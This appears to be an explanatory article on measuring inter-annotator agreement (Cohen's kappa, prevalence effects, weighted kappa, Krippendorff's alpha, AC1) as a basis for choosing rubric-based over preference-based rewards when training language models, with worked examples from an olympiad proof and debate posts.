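# Inter-annotator agreement as a test for choosing between rubric scoring and preference learning

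## What is the difference between scoring by rubric and scoring by preference?

Rubric scoring and preference learning both turn judgments about a text into a number. Developers of large language models need these numbers to compare and train models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

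A rubric is a written set of criteria. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, or gives it points, and computes the score from the marks. In preference learning, a judge picks the better of two answers without stated criteria, and a statistical model learns scores from many such choices. Choosing between the two methods is hardest for semantic properties, such as the validity of a proof or the soundness of an argument, which depend on a text's meaning and can't be settled by matching strings or running a program. Developers often decide by testing agreement. They adopt the rubric if several people apply it separately and mostly give the same marks.

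### A proof and an argument, each scored both ways

The second problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, whose roots are all different and none of them zero. For some k smaller than n, every real factor of P of degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. Suppose a language model returns this proof:

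Assume that all roots of P are real. It is enough to treat n = k + 1, since any k + 1 of the roots give a polynomial with the same property. Dividing P by one linear factor at a time gives n polynomials of degree n − 1. Each has a zero coefficient, which is never the first or the last, so it is in one of n − 2 places. Two of the polynomials therefore have it in the same place, say at xᵐ. Let (x + r) and (x + s) be the factors missing from these two, and let Q be P divided by both. If Q has coefficients bᵢ, then bₘ₋₁ + r·bₘ = 0 and bₘ₋₁ + s·bₘ = 0. Since r and s differ, bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are both zero. The polynomials x³ − 1 and x⁴ − 1 also have two neighbouring zero coefficients, and both have nonreal roots. So Q has a nonreal root, and P has one too, which is a contradiction.

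This answer is invented, but its fault is common. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad solutions by models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, lists "proof by example" as a recurring fallacy, in which the model draws a general conclusion from a few instances. The claim about neighbouring zeros is true for polynomials with distinct roots, but two examples do not prove it.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give a seven-point marking scheme for this problem. A proof earns 1 point for the reduction to n = k + 1, 2 for the shared position of the zero coefficient, 2 for the two neighbouring zeros, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. Specific examples alone earn nothing. The answer above therefore gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, and anyone who disagrees with the mark can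 point to the line they dispute.

To score the same answer by preference, a judge has to compare it with a second answer. The judge will pick the second answer if it is identical except that it proves the last step properly, but will pick the first if the second consists only of examples. In both cases the judge records only which answer is better, so the record doesn't show that the first answer is not a proof.

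The argumentative text comes from *What makes a convincing argument?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016), which collected posts from debate websites. Two of the posts favour compulsory physical education. The shorter one claims that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from lack of physical activity, adds that people are becoming obese, and spells "because" as "cuhz". The longer one gives several reasons, including health and teamwork. Readers found the longer post more convincing. One had stopped reading the shorter post at "cuhz" and another remarked that it contained only one fact, but both reasons produce the same label.

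A simple rubric for the shorter post could have three criteria: the premises are acceptable, relevant, and sufficient for the conclusion. A grader might mark acceptability unmet because the figure has no source. Relevance is met, since inactivity is related to physical education. Sufficiency is unmet because the deaths do not show that compulsory lessons would prevent any. The post therefore scores 1 out of 3, and its spelling does not affect the score. Another grader might find the figure believable and give it 2. An agreement study measures how often graders differ in this way.

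### The two formulas

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the rubric score as a weighted sum. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, with criteria $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$,

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The polynomial proof has weights 1, 2, 2, 2 and marks 1, 1, 1, 0, which gives 5/7, or about 0.71. In their own training runs Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so an answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. They also describe a variant in which a language model reads all the criteria at once and returns a single number. The weighing then happens out of sight, and some of the transparency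 goes with it.

Some real marking schemes do more than add up points. Under the olympiad scheme, a partial proof of the final lemma earns 1 of its 2 points, so an otherwise complete answer would score 6. But the scheme also caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed. A grader has to decide whether an incomplete proof of the lemma is "partial" or "flawed", and two competent graders could decide differently.

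Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide a judgment. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges label each model-written proof correct or incorrect and justify the label in writing. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, uses six levels from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in exposition. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics (one overall judgment), analytic rubrics (a score for each dimension) and atomic rubrics (minimal yes-or-no criteria). They consider the holistic kind a forerunner of true rubrics because it doesn't break the judgment into parts.

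Preference data look different. Each record, in the notation of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, holds a prompt, two answers and one binary label for the preferred answer. To get from such labels to a score, developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number $s$ for each answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

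$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a judge prefers either one is one half. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference $s_A - s_B$, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and no point on the scale marks where an answer starts to count as correct. Judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons alone do not determine how a score on one problem relates to a score on another. The reward model's score for a single answer indicates only where the answer ranks relative to others, and it comes without reasons because the labels contained none. A rubric gives an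 absolute score together with the marks that produced it.

Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that two answers scored separately can be compared by their scores. But a preference can't be converted back into scores, because knowing that A is better than B isn't enough to determine whether A is any good.

Preference learning has other drawbacks. Gunjal and colleagues say that it needs many comparisons and that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Wolfe adds that developers lose control over the individual qualities they care about, since a single label has to cover them all. The reader who gave up at "cuhz" shows how that happens with people, before any model is involved.

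There is also a serious case for scoring by preference. *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) reports that practitioners object that theoretical criteria are hard to apply to real-life arguments, and that it seems much easier to say which of two arguments is more convincing. Habernal and Gurevych explain that a rater who scores an argument in isolation brings prior opinions about the topic, while comparing it with another argument for the same position makes its flaws and strengths stand out. A rater who compares arguments can also respond to a merit that nobody thought to include in a rubric.

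Developers can also combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and reward both when the verdict matches a recorded human preference. This makes the criteria explicit, but they are still judged by whether they lead to verdicts that match human preferences.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks neither method is necessary. A program can compare a final numerical answer with the known one, or run code against unit tests, which are small checks the code must pass. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues note that it is a special case of the rubric formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a $c_1$ that a matching rule or a test run computes. In rubric scoring, a reader rather than a deterministic program evaluates each $c_j$.

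Ma and colleagues give two reasons why proofs can't be graded by final answers alone. Many proof problems have no final answer, since the task is to show that a given statement holds. When there is one, a model can reach it through faulty reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint about mathematical benchmarks that check only final numbers, and had experts grade full solutions instead.

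Formal proof languages such as Lean are a partial solution, because a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean with certainty. But the text to be scored is usually in ordinary mathematical prose, and in 2025 Ma and colleagues judged automatic translation into formal languages brittle and extremely challenging. Even after a successful translation, it can be unclear whether the formal statement matches the theorem that the original proof was meant to establish.

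Everyday arguments are even harder for a program to check. It could check the form of an inference once someone had written it in logical notation, but most of the dispute about compulsory physical education is about whether to believe the premises and whether they are enough to support the conclusion.

### Valid, sound and cogent

In logic, an argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument is sound if its premises are true. A valid proof starts from the problem's hypotheses and established results, and each step up to the claim follows deductively from what came before it.

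Proofs written in prose leave things out, so someone has to decide how much a writer may omit. *The Open Proof Corpus* gave its judges explicit rules on acceptable omissions so that they would not grade too strictly. When graders agree that a proof is valid, they are therefore partly agreeing on a convention about what it may omit.

Soundness is often too strict a standard for arguments outside mathematics. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) observe in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* that most natural-language arguments are defeasible, meaning further information can overturn them. The usual standard for these arguments is cogency, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to draw it.

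Their example is the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates that right. The conclusion follows once a reader adds the unstated premise that the state must never violate such a right. Two people on opposite sides of the debate could agree that it follows but still disagree about whether the argument is sound, because one of them rejects the first premise.

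The definition of cogency requires premises to be acceptable rather than true because the truth is often unclear. A premise is acceptable if the target audience could rationally believe it. If the criterion doesn't name an audience, two raters can disagree about whether a premise is acceptable without either making a mistake.

### The inference from agreement to rubrics

The rubric formula writes each criterion as a function of the prompt and the answer, with no term for the grader. If one careful reader scores $c_j$ as 1 and another scores it as 0, it is not a function of the text alone, and the reward depends on who graded. Chen and colleagues rule this out in their definition of a rubric, which requires criteria that allow independent and reproducible evaluation. The agreement test tries to find out whether a given rubric meets this requirement. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable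 Coding Agents*, accordingly places agreement before automation in her guidance on model graders, though she treats agreement and correctness separately.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two raters beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance, as a share of the most that was possible. With a bar of about 0.7, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Several people apply the criteria independently to the same answers. (Empirical: a matter of how the study ran.)
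2. Their chance-corrected agreement is high. (Empirical: a measurement.)
3. So the property is well enough defined for a grader to check it against the criteria. (Assumption.)
4. So a rubric can replace preference judgments for this property. (Assumption.)

When graders can use expert judgment alongside the criteria, high agreement may owe as much to their shared training as to the wording of the rubric. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking scheme as a detailed reference and not as a rigid checklist, so that an unexpected but correct proof would still earn its points. *QEDBENCH* likewise instructed graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof. Both instructions are sensible, since a scheme written around one solution would otherwise punish originality.

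Step 3 draws a conclusion about the property from how raters behave. If two graders both gave the polynomial proof full marks for its last step because they knew the lemma was true, they would agree perfectly, but both would have missed the gap in the proof.

Step 4 contains a comparison that is missing from steps 1 and 2, because agreement on a rubric doesn't show how well judges would have done by choosing between pairs. Step 4 also depends on later graders reading the criteria as the original raters did. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, the grader was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model.

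## What does a kappa value measure?

Two people who marked proofs valid or invalid by tossing coins would still agree on about half of them. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, to correct for agreement of this kind. The formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

The observed agreement $P_o$ is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. The expected agreement $P_e$ is the share on which they would match if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when $P_o$ equals $P_e$, and negative when $P_o$ is lower than $P_e$.

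Suppose graders A and B mark the same 100 proofs:

| | B: valid | B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| A: invalid | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They agree on 43 + 42 = 85 proofs, so $P_o$ is 0.85. A accepts 50% of the proofs and B accepts 51%, so labels assigned at those rates without reading the proofs would match on 0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.50 of them. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Two graders can therefore reach the usual threshold and still disagree on 15 of every 100 proofs.

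### From agreement to accuracy

Kappa compares raters with each other and not with the truth, but under some assumptions it also indicates how often they are right. Suppose half the proofs are valid, and each rater is right with probability $a$ on valid and invalid proofs alike, independently of the other rater. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $P_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Each label makes up half of each rater's marks, so $P_e = 1/2$. Substituting these gives

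$$\kappa=(2a-1)^2.$$

A kappa of 0.70 then means that each rater judges about 92% of proofs correctly. Both raters misjudge the same proof less than once in 100, so almost every error shows up as a disagreement. A kappa of 0.60 corresponds to 89% accuracy and a kappa of 0.80 to 95%.

If the raters differ in accuracy, the formula becomes $(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$. A rater who is always right and one who is right 85% of the time would also produce a kappa of 0.70, which doesn't show which of the two to trust. The formula also assumes that the raters make errors independently. Raters who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than the formula predicts, so they can reach 0.70 with lower accuracy.

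### The effect of prevalence

Suppose the same two raters judge a different set of 100 proofs, 90 of which are valid. Each rater is right as often as before, so they still agree on 85% of the proofs. Each now marks about 83.5% of them valid, and labels assigned at random with those frequencies would match on 0.835² + 0.165² = 72.4% of the proofs. Kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.724)/(1 − 0.724) = 0.46.

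The general formula follows in a few steps. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, here the share of proofs that are valid. A rater marks a proof valid with probability $p = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-a)$. Then $P_o = 1 - 2a(1-a)$ and $P_e = 1 - 2p(1-p)$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{p(1-p)-a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying out $p(1-p)$ shows that it equals $a(1-a) + \pi(1-\pi)(2a-1)^2$, which gives

$$\kappa=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)(2a-1)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

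The denominator is the variance of one rater's labels, that is, how much they vary from proof to proof. Part of this variation comes from the rater's errors and the rest from real differences between the proofs. Kappa is the share that comes from real differences. In a pile of mostly valid proofs there are few real differences, and the same error rate takes up more of the total. For raters who are right about 92% of the time, the values are:

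| Share of proofs that are valid | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 85% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.08 |

At the same rater accuracy, a set with 10% valid proofs gives the same kappa as one with 90%. To reach 0.70 on either set, each rater would have to be right about 96.5% of the time, making fewer than half as many errors as 0.70 allows when half the proofs are valid. A kappa from one set of proofs therefore doesn't apply to another set with a different prevalence. If a model improves from 50% valid proofs to 90%, kappa drops even if the graders are just as accurate as before.

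Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*, and many researchers now call it the kappa paradox. The effect is partly an artefact, but it also reflects a real drop in agreement about which proofs to reject. In the pile with 90 valid proofs, each rater rejects 16 or 17 proofs, but they agree on only nine of them. When one rater rejects a proof, the other also rejects it just 55% of the time, compared with 85% in the balanced pile. That drop matters to anyone who wants to catch invalid proofs.

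The same pattern appears with real rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Google's model Gemini 3 Flash apply 27 yes-or-no criteria to students' answers to four college chemistry questions, and compared its marks with those of human graders. One of the two raters is a language model here, but the arithmetic is the same. On six of the criteria the model matched the human mark for 27 of 29 answers, or 93.1%, yet kappa ranged from 0 to 0.848:

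| Criterion | Share of all students who met it | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-filled orbitals in valence bond theory | 51.7% | 0.848 | 0.613 to 1.000 |
| Correct hybridization type of nitrogen | 69.1% | 0.847 | 0.589 to 1.000 |
| Correct number of hybrid orbitals | 40.9% | 0.828 | 0.525 to 1.000 |
| Fixed mass of one element | 89.3% | 0.473 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| Mass data in the law of multiple proportions | 88.6% | 0.473 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
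| Elements combine to form compounds | 88.3% | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.000 |

Kappa is 0.473 when both sides mark 26 answers met and one unmet, and the two disagreements go in the same direction. It is 0.000 when one side gives all 29 answers the same mark. The whole difference comes from a single answer that both sides marked unmet. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the model could have reached 93% on the last criterion by marking every answer met.

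The effect also appears across whole questions. In a separate run, the model's marks were 73.7% accurate on the light absorption question and 86.2% accurate on the multiple proportions question, but kappa was 0.49 for both.

A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement over a criterion. On a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation of ionization energy, the model matched the human mark only 15.6% of the time, with a kappa of −0.385. The model tended to give credit where the human grader had given none. Raw agreement distinguishes this case from the compounds criterion, so it is worth reporting next to kappa.

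### When every label is the same

If both raters give every item the same single label, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 1, so kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. In *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators and a language model judged written reasoning from the deception game Avalon on four pass-or-fail criteria. On one criterion, all three passed all 200 samples, so kappa was undefined for every pair. On another, the annotators passed all 200 and the model passed 199, so kappa between each annotator and the model was 0 even though they agreed 99.5% of the time.

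Published tables don't always show when kappa is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models. When raters agree fully, kappa is 1 if they used at least two labels and undefined if they used only one, so the formula cannot produce 0.00. The zero is presumably a convention for the undefined case, but a reader could easily mistake it for a failed test.

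None of these results counts against the criterion. A sample with no failures, or only one, can't show whether the raters would notice failures.

### Sampling error

A kappa from 100 proofs is an estimate, and another 100 proofs would give a somewhat different value. With balanced labels, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items. At a kappa of 0.70 and 100 items this is 0.071, and an approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.56 to 0.84. With 500 items it runs from 0.64 to 0.76. Translated into accuracy, the wider interval covers raters who are right 87% of the time and raters who are right 96% of the time, so their error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 13%.

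A developer who measures a kappa of 0.70 and wants to rule out a true value of 0.60 needs about 200 balanced items. If the true value is exactly at the threshold, no sample size helps, because the estimate will exceed the threshold about half the time.

Skewed labels make the interval wider. For the same raters and 100 proofs, 90 of them valid, the large-sample formula that also allows for error in $P_e$ gives an interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.69. Only ten proofs are invalid, and those ten provide most of the information about how well the raters can spot a bad proof. In Saad and colleagues' study, an annotator and the model agreed on 196 of 200 judgments on one criterion. Kappa was 0.657, with an interval from 0.206 to 0.939.

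They obtained that interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats, and recomputing kappa for each. Rubric studies often resample single marks as if they were unrelated, even though several criteria usually apply to the same answer and one muddled answer can cause several disagreements at once. Rao and Callison-Burch did this, so they call their intervals for pooled criteria descriptive. Resampling whole answers would keep each answer's marks together and would usually give a wider interval.

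### Ordered scales and weighted kappa

Many rubrics have more than two levels, which changes kappa even when raters are equally accurate. If the levels are equally common and errors are spread evenly across the wrong levels, two raters who are each right 85% of the time get a kappa of 0.49 on a two-level scale and 0.67 on a six-level scale like the one in *QEDBENCH*. Raters can therefore reach the bar of 0.7 with lower accuracy on the longer scale.

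Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement alike, so 6 points against 7 counts as much as 0 against 7. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more. The formula can be rewritten as $\kappa = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average observed penalty and $D_e$ is the average penalty that blind labels would incur. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that distance.

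Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, provides an example small enough to check by hand. Ansari and a second rater placed seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale of technical readiness. They gave the same rating to five and differed by one point on two. Ansari's ratings were five 1s, one 2 and one 3, and the second rater's were three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Since both disagreements were a single step, $D_o$ is 2/7, or 0.286, under all three schemes. Only the expected penalty changes:

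| Weights | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.612 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 0.286 | 0.776 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.286 | 1.102 | 0.74 |

Ansari chose quadratic weights before comparing the ratings, reports all three values, and warns that one changed rating would move the weighted value by about 0.13. A less careful writer could have met the threshold by choosing the weights after comparing the ratings.

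Weighting makes sense when a small disagreement does less harm than a large one. In the geospatial study, for instance, all the disagreements on one dimension were between two neighbouring levels, and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.912. But the harm depends on how a developer uses the score. On a seven-point proof rubric, quadratic weights give a disagreement between 6 and 7 only 1/49 of the maximum penalty, yet a developer who keeps only proofs with full marks would keep the proof under one score and discard it under the other.

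Kappa also measures different things under quadratic and linear weights. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) explains that quadratic weights turn kappa into an intraclass correlation, the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. Linear weights turn it into a weighted average of the two-by-two kappas that result from splitting the scale in two at each possible point. Both can give misleading values on some data, and neither removes the prevalence effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of legal summaries and never differed by more than a point. They gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11 with either kind of weight, because almost all the ratings fell in one category.

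### More than two raters

Cohen's formula covers two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of ratings per item. It averages the agreement over all pairs of ratings and computes the expected agreement from the pooled label frequencies of all raters. Different people can rate different items, which suits a large study with many raters. However, the average can hide one weak rater. On a balanced set, if two raters are right 97% of the time and a third is right 75% of the time, kappa is about 0.61 for all three but 0.88 for the two better raters alone.

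One advantage of pooling the frequencies is that the result doesn't rise when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose A and B again agree on 85 of 100 proofs, accepting 43 and rejecting 42, but A accepts the other 15 and B rejects them. Cohen's kappa keeps the two raters' frequencies separate and comes out at 0.71, slightly higher than when the disagreements went both ways. Feinstein and Cicchetti counted this as a second paradox, since a systematic difference in standards should not improve the result. With pooled frequencies, the value stays at 0.70.

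Krippendorff's alpha also has the form $1 - D_o/D_e$. $D_o$ measures disagreement between ratings of the same item, while $D_e$ measures disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole data set regardless of item. Alpha works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and includes a small-sample correction. It can also use a distance suited to the scale, such as 0 or 1 for yes-or-no labels and squared differences for points. For the two-by-two table of proofs, it gives 0.70, like Cohen's kappa. Its flexibility makes it a sensible default when not every rater grades every item. But like kappa, it falls when labels are skewed, and it is hard to interpret unless the study names the distance it used.

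### Coefficients that change the chance correction

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets the expected agreement to the value it would have with balanced labels. For two labels, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, so an observed agreement of 85% gives 0.70 whatever the prevalence. This makes studies with different prevalence comparable, but as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, PABAK depends only on the observed agreement, so it is raw agreement on a different scale.

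The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, in 2001. For two labels, its expected agreement is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that the raters mark valid. This term shrinks as labels become one-sided, whereas Cohen's $P_e$ grows, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement on skewed data. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) used AC1 to check annotations of video clips and reported a value of 0.879 for 91% agreement. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered scales.

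Some technical evidence favours AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The paper also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of chance and so measures something else instead of repairing kappa. Chance agreement can't be observed in a data set, so every coefficient has to assume how raters would label items if they had no real basis for agreeing.

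An extreme case makes the difference clear. Compare the raters from the earlier examples with two people who never read the proofs and mark 90% of them valid at random:

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, half the proofs valid | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 92% accurate, 90% of the proofs valid | 85% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Random labels, 90% marked valid | 82% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

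The random labellers score above 0.7 on AC1, almost as high as people who read every proof. Defenders of AC1 can fairly reply that real graders do read the proofs, and that two experts who both accept 90 good proofs are not agreeing by luck. Kappa discounts much of that agreement. But an agreement study is meant to test whether graders can apply the criteria, so it shouldn't assume that they can. Kappa, reported with the full two-by-two table, is therefore better for deciding whether a rubric separates valid proofs from invalid ones. AC1 is more useful for describing how often the marks coincide, and a threshold set for kappa has no clear meaning when applied to AC1.

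The choice of coefficient can determine whether a reliability check passes. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) set a minimum weighted kappa of 0.60 before its author rescored 144 graded outputs by hand. The pooled kappa was 0.23. On correctness, kappa was 0.30 and AC1 was 0.83, and on completeness they were 0.56 and 0.77. Switching to AC1 afterward would have turned both failures into passes, but the paper kept its original rule and reported that the reliability check had failed.

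## How is the agreement test run, and why is the bar set near 0.7?

An agreement test needs criteria that people can apply, marks that they give independently, and a minimum kappa fixed in advance. Jarmak describes most of this procedure in her chapter on model graders. The procedure resembles that of content analysis, a field of social science in which coders sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories.

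### The steps of an agreement study

1. Experts in the subject write the criteria, with rules for borderline cases. Jarmak's example of a bad criterion is "high quality", which leaves the standard up to each rater. Her better one passes an answer if it does everything requested, breaks no stated constraint, and makes no factual claim that the supplied record fails to support.
2. A few people try out the criteria on a pilot sample and compare their marks. This is when two graders of the polynomial problem might find that they draw the line between "partial" and "flawed" differently.
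3. The experts revise the wording and add the disputed cases as examples.
4. At least two people rate a fresh sample without seeing each other's marks.
5. The developer computes the agreement on each criterion from these marks, before the raters discuss them.
6. The developer accepts the criteria that reach the threshold and revises or drops the rest. A revised criterion goes back to step 4 with new items.

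The sample in step 4 must be new because the raters have already discussed the pilot items, and the experts revised the wording to fit them. It also needs enough failures. Jarmak imagines a stream of 1,000 outputs with 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two clear defects, so she suggests drawing 40 outputs of each kind. The resulting kappa applies to the balanced sample, not the stream, because kappa depends on prevalence.

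Repeating the cycle until kappa clears the bar gives a rubric several chances to pass by luck. Suppose a rubric's true kappa stays at 0.60 however often its developers reword it. With 100 balanced items per round, the estimate has about an 11% chance of exceeding 0.70 in any one round, and about a 43% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. A score of 0.72 could easily be luck. Luck could hardly explain the 0.88 in Jarmak's model case, a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) in which six annotators went through rounds of labelling and revision until kappa reached that level. A developer can guard against a lucky pass by testing the final wording once more on items that nobody has used.

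Researchers disagree about who should do the rating. Jarmak wants domain experts. Jean Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), which urged computational linguists to adopt kappa, argues that subjective coding has no real experts. Carletta agrees with the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff that what counts is how well complete novices manage with written instructions. Novices could rate everyday arguments, but most couldn't follow an olympiad proof. For proofs, a reasonable compromise is to use mathematicians who had no part in writing the rubric, since they can follow the reasoning but have only the written criteria to guide their marking.

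### Why agreement after discussion does not count

After the independent round, raters often settle their differences by discussion or ask a third person to decide. If they settle every difference, their final labels match on every item, so kappa calculated from those labels is 1 however vague the rubric was.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, therefore report agreement from before adjudication. They altered the internal computations of an Italian language model to see whether it would stop repeating falsehoods from its prompts. Two people labelled the new answers with a five-level rubric that included "corrected", "partial" and "degraded". The raters later reconciled their labels under three written rules, but Davide and Collovà explain that the agreement values from before that step show how reliable the rubric itself is.

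Disagreements also helped Davide and Collovà find an unclear label. Annotators sometimes took "no regression" to mean that an answer had not got worse, when it was supposed to mean that the answer had been right from the start. The researchers renamed it "already correct".

Adjudicated labels are still useful as a reference set for testing an automatic grader. Jarmak recommends storing them with each rater's original label and the rubric version, because settling one label can leave the category as ambiguous as before. The next grader will face the same ambiguity without having heard the discussion.

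### The case for the test

Jarmak asks for agreement among experts before anyone automates the grading. If experts apply a criterion inconsistently, a model that reproduces one expert's marks may only have learned that person's habits. Suppose two experts each accept half of 100 proofs but agree on only 65, which gives a kappa of 0.30. A grader that copies the first expert perfectly will disagree with the second on 35 proofs, so matching the first is poor evidence that it can recognize a valid proof.

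Low agreement also limits how accurate the raters can be. When two people give opposite marks on a yes-or-no criterion that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Two experts who disagree on 35 of 100 proofs have made at least 35 mistakes between them. In general, if their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and they agree on a share $P_o$ of the items, then

$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\le\frac{1+P_o}{2}.$$

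At 65% agreement, the raters' average accuracy is at most 82.5%. Unlike the link between kappa and accuracy, this limit doesn't require the raters to make their errors independently. It assumes only that the criterion has a right answer for every item, and a criterion that doesn't isn't fit for a rubric anyway. Failing the test is therefore more convincing than passing it, since a pass leaves room for high accuracy but doesn't establish it.

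The test also needs no answer key, which is an advantage for semantic properties, where any answer key would itself consist of people's judgments. Carletta also argues that if researchers can't show that different people agree on the judgments behind a result, nobody can hope to reproduce it. A rubric score has the same problem if another team would compute it differently.

These are good reasons to measure agreement, but none of them singles out 0.7.

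### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of a questionnaire for child-care providers, Landis and Koch said that these guidelines were arbitrary. The scale has no boundary at 0.7, which falls in the middle of "substantial".

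Krippendorff's thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 reached computational linguistics through Carletta's article. Citing his 1980 textbook *Content Analysis*, she reports that content analysts generally regard values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. This is a custom, but she also passes on one reason for a bar near 0.7, which is that researchers often can't find an association between two variables if the reliability of the coding for both falls below that level.

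A standard formula from test theory shows why. Errors in coding weaken the correlation that a researcher observes:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\kappa_1\kappa_2}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the reliabilities of the two codings, and the errors are independent. If both reliabilities are 0.7, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as 0.21, and a researcher needs about twice as many items to detect it. If both are 0.4, it shows up as 0.12, and the researcher needs about six times as many. The loss grows smoothly as reliability falls, so 0.7 is a reasonable threshold for concern but not a sharp one.

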